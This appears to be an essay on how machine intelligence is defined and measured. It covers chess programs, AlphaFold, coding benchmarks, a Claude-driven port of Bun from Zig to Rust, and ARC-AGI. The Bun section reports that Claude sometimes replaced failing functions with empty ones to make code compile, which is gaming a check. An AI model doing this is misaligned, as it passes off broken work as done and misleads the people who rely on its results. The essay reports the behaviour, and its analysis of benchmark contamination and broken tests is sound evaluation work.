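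Hernández-Orallo had already used this idea in the C-test, which consists of letter series of known complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two simpler series, so the next letter is g. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers then found that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took as evidence that the C-test measured only part of intelligence.

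Their "anytime" test therefore uses environments in which the agent has to act. For example, a ball appears in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee gets a banana for pressing the matching button. The test adapts to the agent's level. Testers can stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. To get useful results from a small sample, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments that respond immediately, separate good agents from bad ones and do not favour high or low scores overall. They also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. These choices are sensible for a practical test, but each changes what the score means, so the score is related to universal intelligence but is not simply an estimate of it.

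### Where people would score

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, gave prototypes of a universal intelligence test to people and to a program that used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards by trial and error. One aim was to check whether the difference in scores matched the expected difference in intelligence. This aim shows how hard it is to avoid using humans as the yardstick, because most researchers would blame the test if a simple program beat the humans.

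Legg and Hutter expect a person to master extremely simple environments, but they do not claim that people would score well. They note that much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses, so some learning programs might come close to people or beat them. A person's score would also depend on how a tester presents an environment. Most people can find their way through a maze in a picture but not through the same maze as a stream of numbers. The formula counts these as two environments, with similar weights if a short program can convert one into the other.

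A low human score would not refute the definition, because the definition does not assume that humans are general. It would support LeCun's view that people overestimate their own generality, though only relative to the chosen machine. The human score does matter for deciding whether AGI has arrived, because the formula gives every agent a number but sets no level at which intelligence becomes general. Anyone who wanted such a level would probably set it at a person's score, which would make humans the yardstick again.

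### A definition based on prediction

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows four standards for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A scientific definition should be similar enough to the everyday concept to replace it in most cases. It should also be exact, fruitful for research and, where possible, simple. The similarity need not be perfect; zoologists, for example, improved the everyday idea of a fish by excluding whales.

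Chen applies these standards to six definitions and finds that Legg and Hutter's is simple but too broad, because it would count tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and high pressure, as intelligent. Chen also argues that it undervalues planning and that nobody can test an agent in every environment. The objection about testing is sound, but the other two apply better to the word "adaptation", which Chen uses to summarise the definition, than to the formula. Tardigrades survive because of their bodies and would probably do badly at the button game. The formula also rewards planning. Legg and Hutter describe a playground where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide and none for climbing it. Climbing and then sliding down brings more than five times the reward of resting for both turns, so an agent that plans ahead scores higher.

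Chen's own definition requires an intelligent agent to make accurate predictions about the future and be able to "benefit from that prediction", an ability Chen calls "gainability". Predictions can be spontaneous, as when someone plans a route, or reactive, as when someone dodges a truck. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One waits to buy oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out when demand is high. They predict equally well, but the second gains more and so counts as more intelligent. To test a laundry robot, Chen would ask it when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, then check how wet the clothes were.

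The proposal is less exact than the formula it is meant to improve on. Chen gives no rule for combining prediction and benefit into one score, so we cannot say whether an excellent forecaster who gains little is more intelligent than a poor forecaster who gains a lot. Chen also concedes that gainability is partly subjective. Whether it is intelligent for an animal to lick its wound depends on whether the observer believes that licking helps.

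Chen's use of similarity to the everyday concept is a more serious problem. Chen rejects defining intelligence as efficiency of learning partly because that would place people far below AI systems, contrary to the prevailing view. But if every definition that ranks machines too high is rejected, the one that remains cannot provide the fair comparison that Chen wants. Chen also concludes that current AI agents cannot count as intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction and gainability, and defends this conclusion by noting that people often see them as unintelligent. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with agents that plan long computer tasks and revise their plans along the way.

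### What the choice of machine decides

Without a human yardstick, researchers still have to choose a reference machine, and this choice, unlike a change of units, can reverse the ranking of two agents. Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose a basket of goods to compare prices in two cities. One city may be more expensive for people who rent flats and the other for people who drive to work. Statisticians publish the basket so that others can check the result with a different one. AI researchers could likewise publish their reference machines, and have more confidence in a ranking that holds on many of them.

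Statisticians can fill a price index's basket with what people buy, but no survey can establish which programs ought to be short. Researchers could give more weight to environments that resemble the world people live in. The scores would probably be more useful, but they would again depend on what matters to humans.

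## Chess as a test of intelligence

Decades before Legg and Hutter published their formula, AI researchers used beating the best human chess player as a simpler test of machine intelligence. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, and many people treated skill at it as a sign of general intelligence, as Ensmenger explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). A computer passed the test in 1997, but hardly anyone concluded that it was generally intelligent.

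### What people expected of a chess machine

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. People generally believed that chess requires thinking, so Shannon expected a successful program to force them either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were more hopeful. In a 1958 paper about their own chess program, they wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger quotes the line from a later article by Simon.

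Simon had made a bolder prediction in a 1957 speech, which Dreyfus (1965) quotes at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon did not require one machine to do everything, so separate narrow systems could have fulfilled these predictions. But in the same speech he predicted that machines would eventually handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In October 1960 the three men's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

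The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the programs lacked something human players have. In one transcript, a player thinking aloud notices an undefended opposing rook, then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus concluded that programs succeed where counting out is feasible and fail where the possibilities multiply too fast. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, in a game recorded in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack” (1967) annotated*. The defeat showed that programs had improved, but because Dreyfus was not a chess expert, it did not show that counting out could produce a champion.

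In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and might answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls that the prediction seemed far-fetched even in 1979. It was still useful because it named other abilities a winning program should have, and so could be proved wrong.

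### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It chose its moves by looking ahead through possible moves and replies, scoring the positions it reached, and working backwards from those scores.

The scoring rule is called an evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts Black's total from White's. Deep Blue's function also included thousands of other features, such as king safety. Grandmasters helped IBM's engineers refine it.

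Suppose the two sides are level and White's queen can take a pawn. White ends up a point ahead if Black overlooks the chance to take the queen, but if Black takes it, White has gained 1 point and lost 9, for a score of −8. White could instead make a quiet move after which Black can do no better than a score of 0. The program scores each move as if Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so it scores taking the pawn at −8 and the quiet move at 0, and plays the quiet move. Computer scientists call this rule minimax, because one side maximises the score and the other minimises it.

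The difficulty is the number of positions. Ensmenger gives an average of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game, counting both players' turns. That makes 38^84, or about 10^133, possible sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to examine. A program therefore has to stop looking ahead after a certain number of turns and may miss a disaster one turn later.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip many positions without changing the move it chooses, so it can search much deeper. Once the program has calculated that the quiet move guarantees 0, it can stop examining the pawn capture as soon as it finds the reply that scores −8. Black's other replies no longer matter, because one good reply is enough to make the capture a mistake. In the ideal case, where the program always examines the best moves first, the number of final positions at an even depth d falls from 38^d to about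 2 × 38^(d/2).

Deep Blue had 480 chips designed only for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, checking every sequence of 12 turns would take more than 1,400 years. Ideal pruning would reduce this to about 30 seconds. Real pruning is less efficient, but Deep Blue typically searched about 12 turns ahead in the few minutes available, and followed forcing sequences, such as series of checks, much further.

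Shannon had described this method in 1950 and expected it to be slow and weak. He preferred programs that, like human masters, examined only promising moves. Dreyfus correctly observed that people play differently, but he mistakenly thought the difference would keep computers from playing well.

### How commentators reinterpreted chess

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in February 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov but had not yet beaten him in a match. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him saying later, more bluntly, "Deep Blue plays very good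 chess—so what?" Hofstadter wanted AI to explain how people think, and Deep Blue did nothing to explain how Kasparov understood a chessboard.

Davis, a computer scientist writing after Kasparov won the 1996 match, lists questions that Deep Blue could not answer, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. A child who has just learned the rules can work out that it cannot, because bishops move diagonally. Davis thought Hofstadter's guess was wrong but the idea behind it was right, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. Davis added that a reasoner able to think abstractly would remain far more adaptable even if a later program beat every human. Davis wrote this before the 1997 defeat, so it was not an excuse for that loss, but no chess result could count against the claim.

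Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, as saying that chess programs captured some of the abilities people use in chess but relied on needing to consider only a few moves at each turn. Ensmenger argues that chess even held AI research back, because fast search won tournaments and distracted researchers from methods with wider uses. On this view, chess was a poor way to test general intelligence or work towards it.

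### AlphaZero

One could defend chess as a test of intelligence by arguing that Deep Blue won in the wrong way. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to learn how a player selects promising moves, but Deep Blue relied largely on fast search instead. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, is a better test of their idea.

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules but no human games or advice about strategy. For each position, a neural network estimated how promising each legal move was and which side was likely to win. A search then explored mainly the promising moves. AlphaZero played against itself, and after each batch of games its training program adjusted the network to better predict the search's choice of moves and the winner.

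In results from 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. Its neural network was doing something like Dreyfus's "zeroing in", though AlphaZero still examined far more positions than a person does.

AlphaZero also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and beat leading programs at both. It was more adaptable than Deep Blue, whose chips were useless for anything but chess. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the method needed exact rules, a clear winner and an enormous amount of practice. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. A machine could therefore play superbly, and search for moves fairly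 selectively, without being able to do anything except play board games, so Deep Blue's use of brute force was not the only problem with chess as a test.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Its best-known description is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. But Tesler's *CV* gives his original wording, from around 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". This is a claim about intelligence itself, whereas the common version is a joke about the boundaries of a research field. Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

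In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck describes a similar pattern, in which people stop treating the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine can solve it. As a result, she observed, the field loses its successes to other disciplines and is left with the problems it has not solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as just computation.

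All three remarks come from people who worked in AI or sympathised with it. They describe what critics did but do not show that the critics were wrong. People might change their criteria to protect the idea that humans are special, or because they learned something about the test from the machine's performance.

### When changing the test is reasonable

Passing a test is evidence of general intelligence only if general systems are more likely to pass it than narrow ones. Suppose that in 1979 someone thought a generally intelligent program would have a 50 per cent chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow program a 1 per cent chance. A win would make the odds that the program was general 50 times higher, so odds of 1 to 10 would become 5 to 1. If that person then learned that a narrow program with fast hardware also had a 50 per cent chance, the odds would return to 1 to 10.

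Among humans, anyone who plays chess well can also hold a conversation and find the way home, and people assumed that a chess-playing machine would need similar abilities. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without them. It was then reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, because a machine's skill at chess was not good evidence that it had other abilities.

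The timing also supports this explanation. According to Ensmenger, after a program that used fast search won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives. Anyone following the field could therefore see the test losing its value more than twenty years before a machine passed it.

Brooks's example is harder to defend. If a system stops being intelligent once people understand it, a complete theory of the brain would make humans unintelligent too. Critics who say that Deep Blue can only play chess are applying a standard that works equally for people and machines, but those who say it is only computing are not, unless they can show that brains do something other than compute.

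### Experiments on shifting criteria

Few experiments have tested why people change their criteria. The most relevant are five studies that Santoro and Monin published in 2023, with 5,111 participants in total. They named their result the AI effect. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the method. The psychologists listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, including logic, language and memory, and ten that seem distinctively human, including humour, morality and love. About 200 people confirmed the division by rating how capable humans and AI were of each. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

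Readers of the AI article rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than readers of the tree article did. In a further experiment, the psychologists told participants only that AI was improving and got the same result. But participants did not rate the shared attributes as less essential, as the psychologists had expected them to. The result only partly fits Tesler's description, in which people dismiss an ability once a machine has it. These participants gave more weight to love but continued to value logic. They were also judging what makes someone human rather than what makes something intelligent.

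*Defending humankind* reports stronger evidence that people protect human uniqueness. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less and found it less creative when its label credited AI instead of a human. The effect was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. However, creativity may depend partly on how a work was made, so the label could be relevant. People who believe that machines cannot create would give lower ratings even if they felt no threat.

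Machines do not always make people emphasise what is special about humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when machines showed social and emotional abilities, people judged human employees to be less human and treated them worse. When the machines' abilities were unlike those of humans, the effect reversed.

None of these experiments followed people who had endorsed a test of intelligence before a machine passed it. Researchers could ask participants to name a test that would be enough to show intelligence, then tell them that a machine had passed it. They could tell some participants that the machine could do nothing else, and others that it could do many unrelated things. Participants who were responding to evidence should abandon the test mainly when told the machine could do nothing else, while those who were protecting human uniqueness should abandon it in both cases.

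### What a fair chess test would have needed

Beating Kasparov cannot be necessary for general intelligence, because almost no human could do it. At most it could be sufficient, and anyone who believed it was should have predicted before the match what else a winning program would be able to do. Hofstadter came close to making such a prediction when he mentioned poetry. The organisers could have tested a prediction of this kind by requiring the same program, without new programming, to answer Davis's questions about chess and then learn an unfamiliar board game from a page of rules and fifty practice games. They could have kept the new game secret and tried it on ordinary people first, to check that humans could meet the standard.

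The organisers should also have invited programmers to try to pass the test with the narrowest system they could build. If such a system passed, the organisers would know that the test was faulty before it produced a famous result. Deep Blue and AlphaZero would both have failed at the first question about bishops, and AlphaZero's method would have needed far more than fifty games of practice. But once the test included the questions and the new game, the match against Kasparov would add very little evidence of generality.

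## Protein folding and writing software as milestones

After chess, AI systems reached two milestones of much greater practical value. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a narrow system, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. By 2026 general-purpose language models could write and repair large computer programs. The two cases help test the argument by LeCun and his co-authors that specialists will outperform generalists. They also include several occasions when researchers replaced a test after machines did well on it.

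### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or digesting food. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work, so they have tried for decades to calculate it instead. The calculation is difficult because a chain could fold in so many ways. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could sit at just three angles, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes.

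Since 1994 researchers have compared their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Entrants predict the shapes of proteins from the order of their amino acids. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers or train a program on them.

The main score is the global distance test. Judges lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and atoms are one to a few ångströms across. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent scores 83.75. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

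AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in 2020, had a median score of 92.4. In the hardest category, proteins unlike any with a known shape, its median was 87. The best entries in that category had typically scored about 40 or less until 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60.

DeepMind's engineers built a lot of knowledge about proteins into AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021. The system starts by finding similar proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, because otherwise they would no longer fit together, so pairs that change together are probably close. The network also keeps a table of how each pair of amino acids is related, and updates it three amino acids at a time. This helps keep the distances consistent, since if A is 3 ångströms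 from B and B is 4 from C, A cannot be more than 7 from C. A final stage turns the table into positions in space, using the known geometry of the chain. The network learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish this built-in knowledge from specialisation. They expect future systems to need less knowledge of proteins from their designers but still benefit from specialising in proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, fits the first part of this prediction because DeepMind removed much of the protein-specific geometry. It could also predict how proteins attach to DNA and to drugs.

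### Folding was not a test of general intelligence

Biologists called protein folding a grand challenge, but apparently no one made a well-known prediction, like Hofstadter's about chess, that a program would need general intelligence to solve it. One reason is that people cannot work out a protein's shape in their heads. The closest thing to a human contest was Foldit, a 2008 online game in which players twisted proteins into shape on a screen. Some players with no training in biology beat the software of the time, so the task did draw on human skill at spatial puzzles. However, Foldit's designers were trying to find better structures rather than measure intelligence.

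People who declined to call AlphaFold generally intelligent were therefore not changing their definition of the term. It cannot read a sentence or play noughts and crosses, and few people had expected it to. Scientists did argue about whether it had solved protein folding, but their dispute was about biology: AlphaFold predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain gets there. CASP's organisers responded to its success by giving more attention to harder problems, such as the shapes of RNA molecules, but this did not diminish the 2020 result.

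### Coding tests from short functions to real repairs

Software has had no single contest like CASP. In 2021 OpenAI researchers released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions for a model to write. In one problem, the model must write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns only the positive ones. A computer runs each answer on several examples and checks the results.

A model may write a different program each time, so the researchers estimated its chance of success within k attempts. If it has written n programs, of which c are correct, the chance that at least one of k chosen at random is correct is

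1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With ten programs, three of them correct, the chance is 30 per cent for one attempt and 1 − 21/45, or 53 per cent, for two. OpenAI's Codex, a language model with extra training on code, solved 28.8 per cent of the problems in one attempt and about 70 per cent in 100. The second figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs works. By 2024 leading general models solved about 90 per cent in one attempt.

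DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) tackled programming contests, where entrants write short programs to solve mathematical puzzles. It generated up to a million programs for a problem, discarded about 99 per cent because they failed the examples in the question, and submitted at most ten of the rest. It did about as well as the median human entrant. In 2025 OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university contest, one more than the best human team. OpenAI said it had not trained any of them specifically for the event.

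Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench (2023) tests this with 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the project's code and a user's description of a fault, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's history. At first the best model solved less than 2 per cent of the problems.

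Flaws in the test caused some of those failures. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI had experts check the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original set and 33.2 per cent on the new one. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent.

That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the test. Engineers had examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one case the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair would fail if it used another name.

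About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, were faulty. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models were close to the highest score they could fairly get. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The likely reason was contamination, meaning the model had seen the test material in training. Given a short extract from one problem's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human programmer's repair. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the same for another problem when given only its identification number.

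The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might also have a strategic motive, since contamination can make rival models look better. But OpenAI published examples from its own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test that the company Scale AI had released in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI examined this test too, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3 per cent must include some broken ones. Models could pass some broken tasks because the tests accepted incomplete repairs.

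### Code that a maintainer would accept

Passing tests is only part of a programmer's job. The people who maintain a project also want code that others can understand and that follows the project's conventions. In June 2026, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark that measures whether code meets such requirements. For the October version, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and marking schemes for projects they maintain.

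The instructions leave some requirements unstated. For example, a user may report a fault in one part of a program when the same fault exists in a similar part nearby, and a thorough programmer would fix both. A solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted score for the requirements they meet. The best score in October was 45.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 5.5. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 per cent, the highest in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because of the weighting, the score does not mean that maintainers would accept 49.1 per cent of its work.

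The standard may be stricter than the one human programmers meet. In 80 per cent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the original. Cognition could check this by having its graders score the original human changes the same way they score the models' work.

### Porting Bun

Benchmarks use small tasks, so large projects are a useful addition. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that the move would take three engineers who knew the code well about a year.

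In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would translate a file, two others, told to assume the code was wrong, would look for mistakes, and a fourth would correct them.

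The first complete version produced about 16,000 errors when engineers tried to compile it, or turn it into a working program. When asked to get the code to compile, Claude sometimes replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones, so Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. Claude then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, until all of them passed. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

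The new version fixed 128 old faults but introduced 19 known new ones, which the team has since corrected. One of the new faults, which a million checks had missed, came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. In Zig, a check in the code always runs. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of the finished product, so a necessary step inside it was left out too.

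There is outside evidence that the result works. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's coding tool had used the new Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found Bun's unreleased version number inside a copy of that tool. The speed of the rewrite avoided a common cause of failure in such projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites planned for nine months can take more than two years because programmers keep adding features to the old version.

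The port was an unusually favourable task, however, because Claude had a complete program to copy and Bun's tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner also chose the goal, designed the process and watched for problems. Deciding what a new program should do, with no old version to copy, would be harder to check.

### Three reasons to replace a test

The coding tests changed for different reasons, and only some of the changes could count as moving the goalposts.

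| Test | Early result | Later result | Why researchers moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% (2021) | about 90% (2024) | solved |
| Programming contests | median entrant (2022) | all 12 problems at a world final (2025) | solved, and unlike most programming jobs |
| SWE-bench | under 2% (2023) | 16% for GPT-4o (2024) | faulty |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% for GPT-4o (2024) | 80.9% (early 2026) | faulty and contaminated |
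| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% eight months later | faulty |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% (October 2026) | 49.1% (November 2026) | still in use |

Replacing a solved test is fair as long as passing it still counts as showing the ability it measured. A model that passes HumanEval can write short functions, regardless of how it later scores on FrontierCode.

Correcting a faulty or contaminated test is also fair, and it can raise machines' scores as well as lower them. Removing bad problems from SWE-bench doubled GPT-4o's score. Researchers who only wanted to deny machines credit would have had little reason to do this.

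It is suspicious when critics say, after a machine passes a test, that the test never measured the job. One way to judge their objection is to check whether people already held the requirement they now cite before the machine succeeded. Open-source maintainers were rejecting correct but messy code long before language models could write any, so FrontierCode's basic standard was not invented to keep machines out. We cannot say the same of every detail in its marking schemes, so scores for human programmers would be useful.

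### Do specialists beat generalists?

AlphaFold is a strong example for the specialist side because it outperformed every other method at its task, and little of what a language model learns from ordinary text would help it predict the positions of a protein's atoms. Repairing a program, by contrast, may require understanding a complaint in English, the mathematics behind a calculation and the purpose of the business that uses the program. Training on many subjects could therefore help a model at this one task.

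Cognition's own model, SWE-2, allows a fairly direct comparison. The company made it by giving extra programming training to Kimi K3, a general model that was already good at code (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2*, 2026).

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| SWE-2, made from Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |

Specialising Kimi K3 improved its score by about six points on each version, but on the harder one the specialist still scored far below Claude Opus 5.5, a general model. Specialising a model can therefore help without making it better than a stronger general one. SWE-2's greater advantage may be its price, since on the easier version it came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64 per cent lower cost. The developers of all these models trained them heavily on code, so even the general ones had special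 preparation.

The same general models have also succeeded in mathematics. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had disproved the 1939 Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerned rules that use polynomials, such as x² + 3y, to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if such a rule passes a certain test of being reversible near every point, another polynomial rule must reverse it everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to have been found by brute force. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Fable models have therefore succeeded at both mathematics and the Bun port, neither of which AlphaFold can do.

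Robot control is a harder test of breadth because language models learn mainly from text and images. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only its notes and code, and then tried it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

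In robotics, general models beat specialist systems on some tests but not others. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from several robot benchmarks, ranked language models first and second in November, ahead of every system designed for robots. But the robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four general models beat specialist systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialist at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

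These results contradict the claim that a specialist must always win. However, Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by using different parts of its network for different tasks. That may well happen, but the exception makes the claim much harder to test, because they could use it to explain any victory by a general model. It also concedes the practical point that a user can get both skills from one system.

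### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a different divide, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In the cases here, both the specialist and the generalists did best on tasks with verifiable answers. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with measured protein structures, Claude could run Bun's tests, and mathematicians could check the Jacobian example by calculation.

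When results are easy to check, developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones, and the finished model can find and correct its own mistakes as it works. Both are harder when success depends on someone's judgement. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro but only 29.3 per cent on the first version of FrontierCode, according to The Decoder. FrontierCode's tasks may also be harder in other ways, which could explain part of the gap, so the scores are only rough evidence that models do worse on work that is harder to check.

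The boundary can also move. FrontierCode turned part of a maintainer's judgement into written requirements, and companies could train models on similar ones. If scores on new projects then rose, some of the gap would have come from a lack of clear feedback rather than a permanent limit on what these models can learn. Ease of checking also doesn't explain every failure. It is easy to see whether a robot has put a box on a shelf, but GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 39 of 100 attempts with the simulated humanoid.

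## ARC-AGI, a test of learning rather than stored skill

The tests in chess, protein folding and programming measured what a system could already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that such tests cannot measure intelligence, however hard they are, and that researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He also designed a set of puzzles to do this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. AI systems have since solved most or all of the puzzles in each of its three versions.

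### How developers can buy skill

Chollet objects to ordinary tests because developers can get a high score by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. He describes a program that stores every situation it has met and the right response to each, then handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples, the program could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for a new game.

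OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because a strong human chess player must have learned the game within one lifetime. Chollet concludes that skill at a task shows intelligence in a machine only if the task consists of learning many new tasks. The developers should also not know the new tasks in advance, or they might work out the solutions themselves and put them into the program.

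### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His formula has four components besides skill itself:

- Scope is the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about, each with a weight for its importance.
- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts practising.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice.
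- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is still missing from the simplest one that fits the practice examples, even with the help of the system's priors.

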